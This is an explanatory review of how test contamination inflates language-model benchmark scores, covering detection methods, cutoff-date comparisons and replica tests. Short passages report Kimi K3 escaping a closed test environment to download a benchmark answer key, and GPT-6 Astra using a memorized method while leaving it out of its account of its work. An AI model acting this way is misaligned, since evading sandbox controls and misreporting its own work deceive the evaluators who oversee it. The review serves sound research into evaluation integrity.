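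According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading tests when it checked GPT-3's training data in 2020. It used a looser rule, which flagged any item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. In reading tests, such a run often comes from the passage rather than the question. But if the flags are right, exposure to those tests was already so high by 2020 that it could hardly increase.

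Developers can try to keep known test material out of their training data. MMLU was released with a list of web pages to exclude. Li and colleagues found that blocking those pages would have removed 1.5% of the contaminated items they detected, and blocking the entire websites that host them would have removed 21%. The questions had spread to other sites. A filter built when a test is published therefore becomes less effective as the test ages, so exposure would grow with benchmark age even for developers who filter carefully.

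Li and colleagues also compared models' scores on items they had found online with scores on items they had not. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 11 points higher on the items found online for ARC and 6 points higher for HellaSwag. The 7-billion version scored 6 and 5 points higher. If larger models make more use of what they have seen, exposure could raise scores more as models grow, even with the same training data. On MMLU, though, they found no consistent advantage at any model size. The gaps are also weak evidence that exposure raised the scores, because questions that circulate widely may be easier or cover better-known facts.

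### Recall tests

A recall test requires access only to the model, so it works even when the training data is private. The tester gives the model part of a test item, or other items from the same test, and checks whether it produces text that it could hardly produce without having been trained on it. OpenAI used this kind of test to audit the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) ran two such tests on six chat models, using 513 questions from MMLU. In the first, they hid one of the wrong answer options and asked the model to write it. In the second, they removed the longest word from the question and asked the model to fill it in. They counted a question as contaminated if the model reproduced at least half of the hidden option's words or the exact missing word. By this standard, 66% to 77% of the questions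 were contaminated, depending on the model.

Those figures are much too high to take as exposure rates, because a good language model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and the wrong options in a multiple-choice question tend to resemble each other. Reproducing a wrong option word for word is better evidence, and five of the six models did so for 13% to 21% of the questions. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, never did, and it also failed to fill in a single missing word. In a companion test it answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing, so the scoring script may have misread its output. The paper estimates how much contamination raised scores by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than by measuring the effect.

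### Base models that write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study from the research groups GAIR and Xinxu AI, reports a more convincing test of four base models, which have only been pre-trained and will continue any text they receive. The models, all from Chinese companies, are ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from Baidu, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base from DeepSeek, Hy3-preview-Base from Tencent and MiMo-V2.5-Base from Xiaomi.

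The researchers gave each model a few solved examples followed by one test question, as in an ordinary evaluation, and let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model will go on to produce more questions in the same format. The researchers compared these with the test questions that did not appear in the prompt, so a complete match is hard to explain unless the model had been exposed to that question before.

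A match requires the model to reproduce the full question, all the answer options or the accompanying passage, and the reference answer. For HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, the model has to reproduce the whole task description and the benchmark's own solution. A different working program does not count, even if only the variable names differ. The matching rule ignores only differences in capitalization and spacing.

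ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval, while DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%. After solving one problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling "examble". The table shows five of the 20 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
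| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The WinoGrande row shows that a model can reproduce a test item without having seen it in training. The test consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other. All four models reproduce about the same share, as expected if they all work from the paired sentence. The researchers do not count these matches as evidence of a leak.

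A low figure is much less informative than a high one. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with tougher checks and, in some cases, different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% count under the strict rule because the solutions had to match as well. The runs also stopped at a fixed length, possibly before the model finished an item. And a model can have learned an answer without reproducing the question. The researchers note that a result of zero does not show that the training data was clean.

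The estimates for MMLU show how much the choice of method matters:

| Study | What counts as a match | Share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | At least 80% of the question's 50-character stretches are in a corpus | 9% to 28%, depending on the corpus |
| Li and colleagues | A close match is on a web page captured by Common Crawl from 2020 to 2023 | 29% |
| Reddy M and Karmakar | A chat model fills in a hidden option or word | 66% to 77%, depending on the model |
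| *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | A base model writes out the question, options and answer | Under 0.1% to 6.9%, depending on the model |

Comparing an older estimate from the last row with a newer one from the third would show a very large increase in contamination, caused entirely by the change of method.

### The Anti-Hack score

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also recalculates the models' scores as an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every reproduced item as wrong instead of removing it. The average score over the 20 benchmarks falls from 78.0 to 76.5 for DeepSeek's model, from 79.9 to 78.6 for Hy3 and from 80.0 to 75.0 for MiMo. ERNIE's average falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first place to last.

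This adjusted score assumes that ERNIE would have failed every item it could recite, so it does not estimate what ERNIE would have scored without exposure. On OpenBookQA, the adjustment lowers ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2%. DeepSeek's model recited none of that test and still scored 95.8%, so most of the questions are easy for a model of this kind.

The study's tables also let readers calculate ERNIE's accuracy on the items it did not recite. On OpenBookQA it got 97% of those right, compared with 99% of the recited ones. It solved all six HumanEval problems it did not recite. The gap is larger on GSM8K, at about 87% against 92%, and larger still on GPQA, at 50% against 76%. Scoring ERNIE only on the unrecited items in every benchmark would lower its average by about one point instead of 16.6, and it would stay in first place.

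One point is probably an underestimate. A model that recites 158 of 164 problems has almost certainly seen the other six too, so those six can't show how it performs on unseen problems. The true effect on the average is probably between one and 16.6 points, and whether the ranking reverses depends on its size. GPQA gives the clearest sign of inflation. ERNIE scored 59% on the whole test, while the other three models scored between 48% and 51%. On the questions it did not recite, ERNIE scored 50%, about the same as the others. Exposure may therefore have added around nine points, unless the recited questions are also easier.

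### Hidden grading rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Chat models and agents rarely continue a test item the way a base model does, so the same study looked for different evidence of contamination in two models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to complete by typing commands and grades the results with hidden tests. If the agent states a requirement that appears only in those tests, it may have seen them in training.

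The study repeats work by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research. They found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

The replication used one attempt per task and found a difference in the same direction, but a less clear one. K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 on 1. The researchers then wrote the opening of each model's reasoning so that it began by listing the model's instructions. With this opening, K3.1 Pro listed hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6.

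Some of these matches may be good guesses. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without giving the range of each voice. K3.1 Pro listed the four ranges that the hidden test checks, but harmony textbooks give conventional ranges for choir voices. An automatic judge decided what counted as a hidden rule, and it may have made mistakes. K3's six cases suggest that guesses and misjudgements produce some matches, but not that they could easily explain K3.1 Pro's rate, which is more than five times as high. Guessing is even less likely to explain why K3.1 Pro kept to a rule that the edited task contradicted.

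This is the study's closest thing to a comparison over time, because both models come from one developer and share the same pre-training. K3 came out in July 2026, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro, released that October, as a post-trained version of it. Whatever made the newer model state more hidden rules was therefore probably in the post-training data. A search of web crawls would not find it, and the pre-training cutoff date would not reveal it.

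### Is contamination accelerating?

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* says in its subtitle that contamination "has worsened sharply in the past month", but its evidence from base models does not show this. The study tested one model from each of four developers, all from 2026, and found a very large spread between them. That spread may reflect how each developer filters its data, or whether somebody added a benchmark file to it. Showing acceleration would require testing earlier models from the same developers. Several of them have published the weights of older base models, so anyone could run the same test on those.

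If developers differ this much in how exposed their models are to test items, a trend line through the top scorers is more likely to include a heavily exposed model than a clean one of the same ability. The line could then become steeper even if average exposure stayed the same, as long as exposure increased at the most exposed developers.

Other surveys of several models have a similar limitation. Reddy M and Karmakar's six models come from four developers and were released within about a year of each other. The newest, Qwen3-235B, has the highest rate of wrong options reproduced word for word, at 21%, but DeepSeek-V3's rate is nearly as high, and differences in size and training data could explain the gap. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) lists reported cases by corpus and model, such as HumanEval in GPT-3.5 and GSM8K in an early Qwen model. The number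 of reported cases depends on where researchers have looked as well as where contamination exists, so an increase would not show that exposure is rising.

### Finding the answers during the test

A model with internet access can look up published answers that it never saw in training. In August 2026, the security firm Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3 on a cybersecurity benchmark in what was meant to be a closed environment. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the model got online, downloaded the benchmark's answer key from the code-sharing site GitHub and read the solution.

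A model can look up answers during a test if they are online and it can reach them, regardless of its training cutoff. Both conditions become more likely over time, since solutions accumulate as a benchmark ages and evaluators increasingly test newer models as agents with tools. An older chat model that could only reply with text could not look anything up. The resulting score inflation would therefore favour newer models, and neither a corpus search nor a recall test would detect it. Evaluators have to block access to the answers or read the log of what the model did during the test.

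## Comparing scores before and after a cutoff date

Corpus searches and recall tests can establish that a model saw a test item, but they show little about how much that raised its score. Another method is to compare the model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. A model whose training data ends in September 2021 may have seen a programming puzzle from August 2021, but it can't have seen one from October. If it does worse on the newer puzzles, a pattern known as post-cutoff decay, part of its score on the older ones may come from having seen them. The comparison needs only dates and scores, so outsiders can run it on models whose training data is private.

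Researchers either test one model on items published before and after its training cutoff, or test models released before and after a benchmark on that benchmark. The second method is closer to how trend lines are made, but its results are harder to interpret because newer models are usually both more capable and more exposed to the benchmark.

### Codeforces and Project Euler

In March 2023 the researcher Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest pre-2021 problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, followed this up with about 8,100 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and about 840 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing code. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which both had a stated cutoff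 of September 2021. The final version of the paper has the title *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*

A drop after September 2021 would be hard to interpret by itself, because the contest organisers might have started setting harder problems. Roberts and colleagues therefore also measured each problem's popularity, by counting how often its name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories. They fitted a regression of the form

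pass rate ~ (difficulty + log popularity) × after cutoff

The pass rate is the share of a problem's test cases that the model's program passes. The multiplication lets difficulty and popularity have different effects before and after the cutoff. The table gives the odds ratios for popularity on Codeforces, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means popularity makes no difference.

| Model | Problems before the cutoff | Problems after the cutoff |
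|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

Before the cutoff, each unit of log popularity raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 4.5%, so five units raised them by about a quarter. After the cutoff, popularity had no effect. If popular problems were simply easier to program, popularity should have helped with the newer problems too. The two intervals for GPT-4 are far apart, so the smaller number of newer problems can't explain the difference. One weakness is that the GitHub counts date from July 2023, when the newer problems had had less time to spread, so their counts may partly measure something else.

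The pattern for GPT-3.5 is much less clear, because its two intervals overlap. Roberts and colleagues suggest that its training data may include some problems from after its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues later found that one version of GPT-3.5 contains information about some news up to April 2022, which makes this more plausible.

Among Project Euler problems published before the cutoff, each extra unit of log popularity raised GPT-4's odds of solving a problem by 48%. Neither model solved any of the 70 or so newer problems. This is a large drop, but with no successes to analyse, the regression can't show whether popularity stopped mattering.

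The researchers also asked the models for a Codeforces problem's title given its number, and for its topic tags given its title and number. The models were no better at naming more popular problems, and were worse at tagging them. This doesn't fit the simple view that more copies of a problem improve recall of everything about it. The models may have learned how to solve a problem from copied solutions without learning its title or tags.

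GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had the same stated cutoff, yet popularity helped GPT-4 more. Li, Guerin and Lin saw a similar difference between the larger and smaller versions of Llama 2. But two pairs of models are too few to establish that stronger models gain more from the same exposure, and GPT-3.5 may not have had a clean set of newer problems.

### Monthly curves in LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 programming problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and labelled each with its contest date. It compared models only on problems newer than the models' training cutoffs, and used a model's release date if its developer had published no cutoff.

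In a month-by-month comparison, a DeepSeek model did much worse on problems that the contest site LeetCode published from September 2023 onward, the month of the model's release. GPT-4o's scores fell on problems from November 2023 onward, just after its October cutoff. Codestral's scores fell on problems published after January 2024. Codestral is a coding model from the French company Mistral.

The different dates make these drops more convincing. If LeetCode had made its contests harder in September 2023, all three models should have done worse at that point. A change in the problems can't easily explain why each model's scores fell in a different month, near that model's own cutoff or release. The exact timing is uncertain, however, because the benchmark has only 235 LeetCode problems, or about 18 a month. A monthly score near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 12 points, so a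 drop is good evidence only if it lasts several months.

### Newer models and InteractBench

In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar break in newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their benchmark has 322 contest problems in which part of the input is hidden, and the model must write a program that obtains it by querying a judge program. For each year, they averaged a model's score over all problems from that year onwards. As the starting year advanced, the averages of all six models they checked changed gradually, with no sharp drop.

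This is weak evidence that the models' scores are clean, because averaging over all later years smooths out a sudden change. Suppose a benchmark has the same number of problems from each year between 2018 and 2025, and a model solves 60% of those published up to 2024 and 40% of those from 2025.

| Problems included | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2018 to 2025 | 57.5% |
| 2022 to 2025 | 55% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 53% |
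| 2024 and 2025 | 50% |
| 2025 only | 40% |

The true drop is 20 points, but the averages fall gradually and show only a 10-point step at the end, where the fewest problems remain. The analysis also uses calendar years instead of each model's cutoff, so a model with a mid-year cutoff would have seen some of that year's problems and not others.

Contamination may not cause a sudden drop in scores at the cutoff. Solutions, discussions and copies build up after a problem is published, so the training data may contain hundreds of them for a problem published three years before the cutoff but only a few for one published a month before. Scores would then decline gradually as publication dates approach the cutoff, and a researcher looking for a sudden drop would miss the effect.

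### Questions from arXiv papers

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (*Test of Time*, 2025) tested whether the decline in scores after a cutoff date depends on how researchers write the questions. They started from 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted from May 2023 to June 2025 on arXiv, a site where scientists share papers before publication. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from some of these papers into questions with a single definite answer that takes at least five steps of reasoning. After automatic filtering and a manual check, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained.

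Eight models from four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025, answered the questions. On average, they scored 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs than on questions from papers published before (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78, *p* = 0.010). If having read the papers helped, they should have scored higher on questions from the earlier papers.

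Most of this rise comes from physics, where all eight models improved, by an average of 3.6 points. In mathematics the average rise was 0.8 points, and two models did worse after their cutoffs. The significance test treats the 16 results, one per model and subject, as independent, but all eight models answered the same questions. If the physics questions became easier over the period, every model's physics result would have moved up together. The *p*-value therefore overstates the evidence for a real rise, though there is still no sign of a general decline.

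The researchers then blanked out five terms in each of 400 paper abstracts from the same source and asked three of the models to fill them in. All three did slightly worse on papers published after their cutoffs. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Generated questions, physics | Generated questions, mathematics | Fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +3.7 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
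| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.1 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.5 | +4.1 | −1.5 |

The declines in the last column are small. With 2,000 blanks split evenly around a cutoff, chance alone would produce a standard error of about two points. The researchers found larger declines, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, when they tested three older models on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the papers behind RealMath, an earlier benchmark. Those results are better evidence that this format produces decay.

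Even so, a model may fill in a blank correctly without having seen the abstract. One question asks for the missing word in "the [blank] Schur process", and the answer, "symplectic", appears later in the same passage. For other blanks, a model may benefit from having read different papers on the same topic from the same period. Its advantage on older abstracts would then partly reflect familiarity with the field's vocabulary.

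### Rewriting LiveCodeBench

The same team used o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems while keeping the method of solution. In one example, a task about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became a task about finding two weights in a list with a given total. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear decline at the cutoff on the original problems, but it disappeared on the reworded ones.

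Zhang, Dev and colleagues conclude that post-cutoff decay is a fragile signal, since simply rewriting the problems can remove it. But the result also strengthens the case that contamination caused the original decay. If the newer LeetCode problems had simply been harder, they should have stayed harder after rewording. A decline that depends on the wording would be expected if the models recognised the older problems. This argument holds only if the rewriting did not change the difficulty of the old or new problems. It would be more convincing if the decline disappeared because scores on the older problems fell than if it disappeared because scores on the newer problems rose.

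A third experiment used multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. Scores fell after the cutoff by 2.7 points for GPT-3.5, 1.0 for GPT-4 and 7.6 for GPT-4o mini. Rewording the questions reduced the decline to 0.6 points for GPT-3.5 and 5.0 for GPT-4o mini, and turned GPT-4's decline into a rise of 2.8. Scores on such questions should fall even if no test item has leaked, because training data that ends in 2023 can't include the winner of a 2024 election. This probably explains why most of GPT-4o mini's decline remained after the rewording.

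### Tracing answers to training documents

To examine what happens inside a model, Zhang, Dev and colleagues used OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. They picked 40 arXiv papers known to be in that data and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one generated question from each. They then estimated which training documents had contributed most to the model's answers, using a method called influence functions:

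influence(*z*) ≈ −∇*f*ᵀ (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* is the model's log-probability for the answer, and *L*(*z*) is its prediction error on training document *z*. The gradients ∇ describe how each changes when the model's weights change. *G* describes the curvature of the error, *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A document has high influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

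The researchers ranked 10,000 training documents for each question. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first in 31 of 40 cases and was always in the top three. For the generated questions, it ranked first in 7 cases and was in the top three in 10 cases.

Part of this difference comes from the format. A fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract, so its gradients will resemble those of the paper it came from. The experiment also doesn't measure whether training on the papers made the answers more accurate. But it shows that a paper can be in the training data and have little detectable influence on the answer to a difficult question about it.

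### Drift in difficulty

For a single model, the change in score at the cutoff combines two effects:

score after − score before = drift − exposure effect

Drift is the change in score between older and newer items that a model would show even if it had seen none of them, because the newer ones are easier or harder. The 2.19-point rise in *Test of Time* is consistent with an exposure effect of zero if the newer questions are 2.19 points easier, and with an effect of 2.8 points if they are 5 points easier. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers on arXiv may include more trivial results, which would make newer questions easier. A fall of five points might likewise come entirely from harder questions.

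Contest problems also change over time. Roberts and colleagues found that the typical input in a Codeforces problem's public test cases grew from 18 characters before September 2021 to 38 afterwards, while hidden test inputs grew only from 21 to 27. On the later problems, the models they tested passed a larger share of the hidden tests than of the public ones, although the public tests are supposed to be the simple examples.

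Models with different cutoffs can help separate drift from exposure. In *Test of Time*, two of the eight models have cutoffs in October 2023, so all papers from the next 20 months are new to them. A steady rise in their scores over those months would be drift, and researchers could subtract it from the score changes of models with later cutoffs. This assumes that when questions get easier for one model, they get easier for the others by a similar amount.

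A question generated from a theorem has its answer in the source paper, so a model that trained on the paper was exposed to the answer. If researchers can rule out drift and the model does no better on questions from that paper than on questions from unseen papers, the exposure had little effect on its score.

### Cutoffs that leave few new items

Date comparisons become less precise when a model's cutoff is recent, because few newer items exist. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, notes that cutoffs in mid-2026 leave only a few months of new tasks. LiveCodeBench gathered about 39 problems a month. At that rate, a model with a June 2026 cutoff would have about 200 unseen problems by the end of November, and a score of 50% on them would have a margin of error of seven points either way. An exposure effect of three or four points would be too small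 to detect with confidence, but a growing effect of that size could noticeably steepen a trend.

The cutoff date may also be unclear. The same review reports that the pre-training data for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025, but its post-training data runs to May 2026. The reviewers found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot, so anyone testing these models has to estimate it. If some items treated as new were in the training data, the two groups become more alike and the measured decay shrinks.

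### Models released before and after a dataset

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, compared models of different ages on the same datasets. They tested five models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and seven open models on 16 classification datasets, where the model has to choose a label such as "positive" or "negative". They use "task contamination" to mean that the training data contained worked examples of the task, whether or not those examples were test items. The term therefore also covers much of what others call training on the test task.

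The study found that models beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always choosing the most common label, more often on datasets released before their training data was collected. Li and Flanigan also identified 51 pairings of a model with a newer dataset in which the model could not produce examples of the task when asked. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these pairings.

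To check for drift, Li and Flanigan compared each dataset's release year with the accuracy of models trained specifically on that dataset. They found no relationship (*R*² = 0.001) after excluding tasks they knew to be hard for language models, such as GSM8K. But the mix of models also differs between the older and newer datasets. More datasets were released after the older models' training cutoffs, so about half of the results on newer datasets come from the four models with the earliest cutoffs, which were also among the weakest. Li and Flanigan partly address this by comparing older and newer datasets within each model, and they still find a difference.

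Li and Flanigan's most useful comparison for trends is within the GPT-3 series. From davinci-001 to davinci-002, accuracy rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on those from 2021 or later. A general improvement in ability should have raised both. But the nine older datasets all came out by 2019, and davinci-001's training data runs to October 2019, so it could already have been trained on most or all of them. Later web pages alone are therefore unlikely to explain the rise. OpenAI had also changed the post-training, and Li and Flanigan suspect that this taught the newer model certain established tasks. Newer models can therefore improve on old tests even when a later cutoff makes them little more likely to have been trained on the test items.

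A dataset can also leak before its publication date. FOMC, a dataset of statements about US monetary policy, came out after the GPT-3 models' cutoffs, but later versions of GPT-3 did surprisingly well on it. Its creators had run experiments on GPT-3 before publishing, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have trained on those inputs.

Li and Flanigan searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on Meta's LLaMA, for task examples. Vicuna's data included 33 examples of RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and its accuracy on RTE was 10.6 points higher than LLaMA's. But Alpaca's largest gain, 24.2 points, was on a dataset for which they found no examples. Because accuracy can rise that much when no examples are found, a gain on a single dataset is poor evidence that examples in the data caused it.

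### AIME 2025 and MATH-500

A newer approach uses a model's score on one benchmark to predict its score on another. Jain and colleagues had earlier compared HumanEval and LiveCodeBench scores informally in a similar way. Some models did well on both, while others, mostly fine-tuned open models, did well only on HumanEval, which suggested that they had overfitted to the older test.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study mainly of what accuracy a given amount of training compute can buy, turned this idea into a statistical test. They asked whether models released after the AIME 2025 competition did better on it than their scores on MATH-500, an older set of 500 competition problems, would predict. Their equation is

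logit(*y*/100) = α + β·logit(*m*/100) + γ·post + error

where *y* is a model's percentage score on AIME 2025, *m* is its score on MATH-500, and logit converts a score to log-odds. The variable "post" is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025 and 0 for earlier ones. If the newer models had learned the AIME questions, γ should be positive.

γ was positive but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15) among the 90 models whose MATH-500 scores fell in the range that both groups covered. Zhang, Jin and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence of inflated AIME scores, but that a modest effect remains possible. A *p*-value of 0.15 corresponds to an estimate about 1.45 standard errors above zero, so the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 2.4 times the estimate.

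The test probably underestimates contamination because it sorts models by release date. *Test of Time* lists knowledge cutoffs of June 2024 for o4-mini and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models came out after the competition, but if those dates are right, neither could have seen the questions in training. Including such models in the later group pulls γ towards zero.

Contamination of MATH-500 can hide the effect as well. All 90 models came out after MATH-500, so any of them may have seen it. If exposure raised their log-odds on MATH-500 by the same amount, α would absorb the difference and γ would be unaffected. But if the newer models gained more from exposure to MATH-500, the regression would overestimate their ability and predict higher AIME scores for them. On average, for a given β,

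measured γ = AIME exposure effect − β × growth in the MATH-500 exposure effect

with both effects in log-odds. In a hypothetical example, β is 1, and an older model with no exposure to either test scores 80% on MATH-500 and 30% on AIME. A newer model would score 90% and 49% without exposure. Exposure adds 0.4 to its log-odds on each test.

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | AIME score predicted from MATH-500 | Measured γ |
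|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 90% | 49% | 49% | 0 |
| Exposure to AIME only | 90% | 59% | 49% | 0.4 |
| Exposure to both | 93% | 59% | 59% | 0 |

Learning the AIME questions raises the newer model's AIME score by ten points, but an extra three points on MATH-500 are enough to make that AIME score look normal. The test therefore measures whether AIME inflation grew faster than MATH-500 inflation. If all public mathematics benchmarks are leaking at a similar rate, the test won't detect the inflation, for the same reason that a stitched index can absorb inflation shared by all its benchmarks.

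A positive γ would not prove contamination either. Developers may have improved their models' reasoning in ways that help more with hard AIME problems than with the easier ones in MATH-500. Experiments that train otherwise similar models, each on text from a single, different year, avoid this problem because the models differ mainly in their training data.

### A research task with a published answer

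Exposure can also change what a test measures. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents had to invent a new method for post-training language models. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, so they could know about SDPO only from training.

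OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers excluded gains from repeated runs and allowed for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

By the time the researchers finished their report, newer models had been released whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, using a method it derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its account of the work did not include SDPO, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorization. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several failed experiments.

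A chart of scores by release date would make the step from Sol to Astra look like growing inventiveness, but Astra already knew an answer that Sol had to discover. Some of the step may still reflect greater ability, since Astra had to turn what it remembered into working code. To see how much knowing the answer helps, the researchers also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. This comes close to measuring an exposure effect directly, because only the model's access to the answer changes. Even with the paper, Fable 5 did not match SDPO's results.

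## Comparing old test items with freshly written ones

Date comparisons need items newer than a model's cutoff, and few exist for recent models, but researchers can write new ones. A matched replica is a set of new items meant to equal an older benchmark in content and difficulty. If a model scores 80% on the old items and 74% on the replica, researchers usually read the six-point gap as overfitting, meaning the model does better on the old items than on others of the same kind. In 2019, before today's chatbots, Benjamin Recht and colleagues used this method to make new versions of two image-recognition tests, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and compared existing classifiers' accuracy on the old and new versions.

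### What the gap contains

Like a change in score at a cutoff date, the gap mixes exposure with difficulty:

old score − new score = exposure effect + extra difficulty of the new items

If a replica test is three points harder than the original, a model that was never exposed to the original will look overfitted by three points, so researchers have to compare the tests' difficulty first. They can't use current language models for this, because those models may have been trained on the old items. They have to rely on human test-takers, models trained before the old test came out, or features of the items, such as the number of steps in a solution.

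### When a gap bends the trend

A gap between scores on old and new items distorts the trend only if it changes with release date. Researchers can test for this by giving both sets of items to successive models that are otherwise comparable, such as two generations of similar size from one developer, and checking whether the gap widens.

Suppose that accuracy on new items rises from 50% to 70% in two years, and that the replica is perfectly matched.

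| | Older model | Newer model | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items | 50% | 70% | 10 points a year |
| Old items, constant gap of 8 points | 58% | 78% | 10 points a year |
| Old items, gap growing from 2 to 8 points | 52% | 78% | 13 points a year |

The growing gap between scores on old and freshly written items makes progress look 30% faster than it is. The newer model has the same scores whether the gap is constant or growing, so testing only the latest models can't show which is the case.

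This test also works with an imperfect replica. If the new items are three points harder for both models, the gap grows from 5 to 11 points instead of from 2 to 8, which is still an increase of six points.

Harder items rarely lower every model's score by the same number of points. If the new items are harder by one unit of log-odds and no model has seen either set, a model that scores 50% on the old items scores 27% on the new ones, a gap of 23 points. A stronger model that scores 88% on the old items scores 73% on the new ones, a gap of 15 points. The gap narrows as models improve, even with no exposure. A badly matched set of new items can therefore hide a growing exposure effect, so it helps to check the gap in log-odds as well as in points.

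Even the constant eight-point gap in the table grows in log-odds, from 0.32 for the older model to 0.42 for the newer one.

### GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K that the data company Scale AI commissioned for about $180,000. People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that take the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that takes as many. A second person then solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. This check and a quality audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers then dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.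 This left 1,205 problems.

Three tests compared the newly written GSM1k problems with the older GSM8K ones. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people given 15 minutes per set solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models trained on data older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

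The model check is weak because one of its two models, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set. The human check is better but small. The difference of 0.29 problems has a standard error of up to 0.4, so GSM1k could be slightly harder than GSM8K or considerably easier.

The largest gap was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which solved 43.7% of the GSM8K problems and 35.7% of the new ones. All six models in Microsoft's Phi family did worse on GSM1k, by 1.1 to 6.3 points, and so did nine of the ten Mistral models, by 0.9 to 3.5. A single gap has a standard error of about two points for a model that solves half the problems, so a consistent pattern within a family is better evidence than any one model's result. GPT-4o had a gap of 0.2 points, and Claude 3 Opus did 2.2 points better on the new problems.

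Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gaps in frontier models. Strong models may solve the problems whether or not they have seen them, or their developers may filter training data more carefully. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

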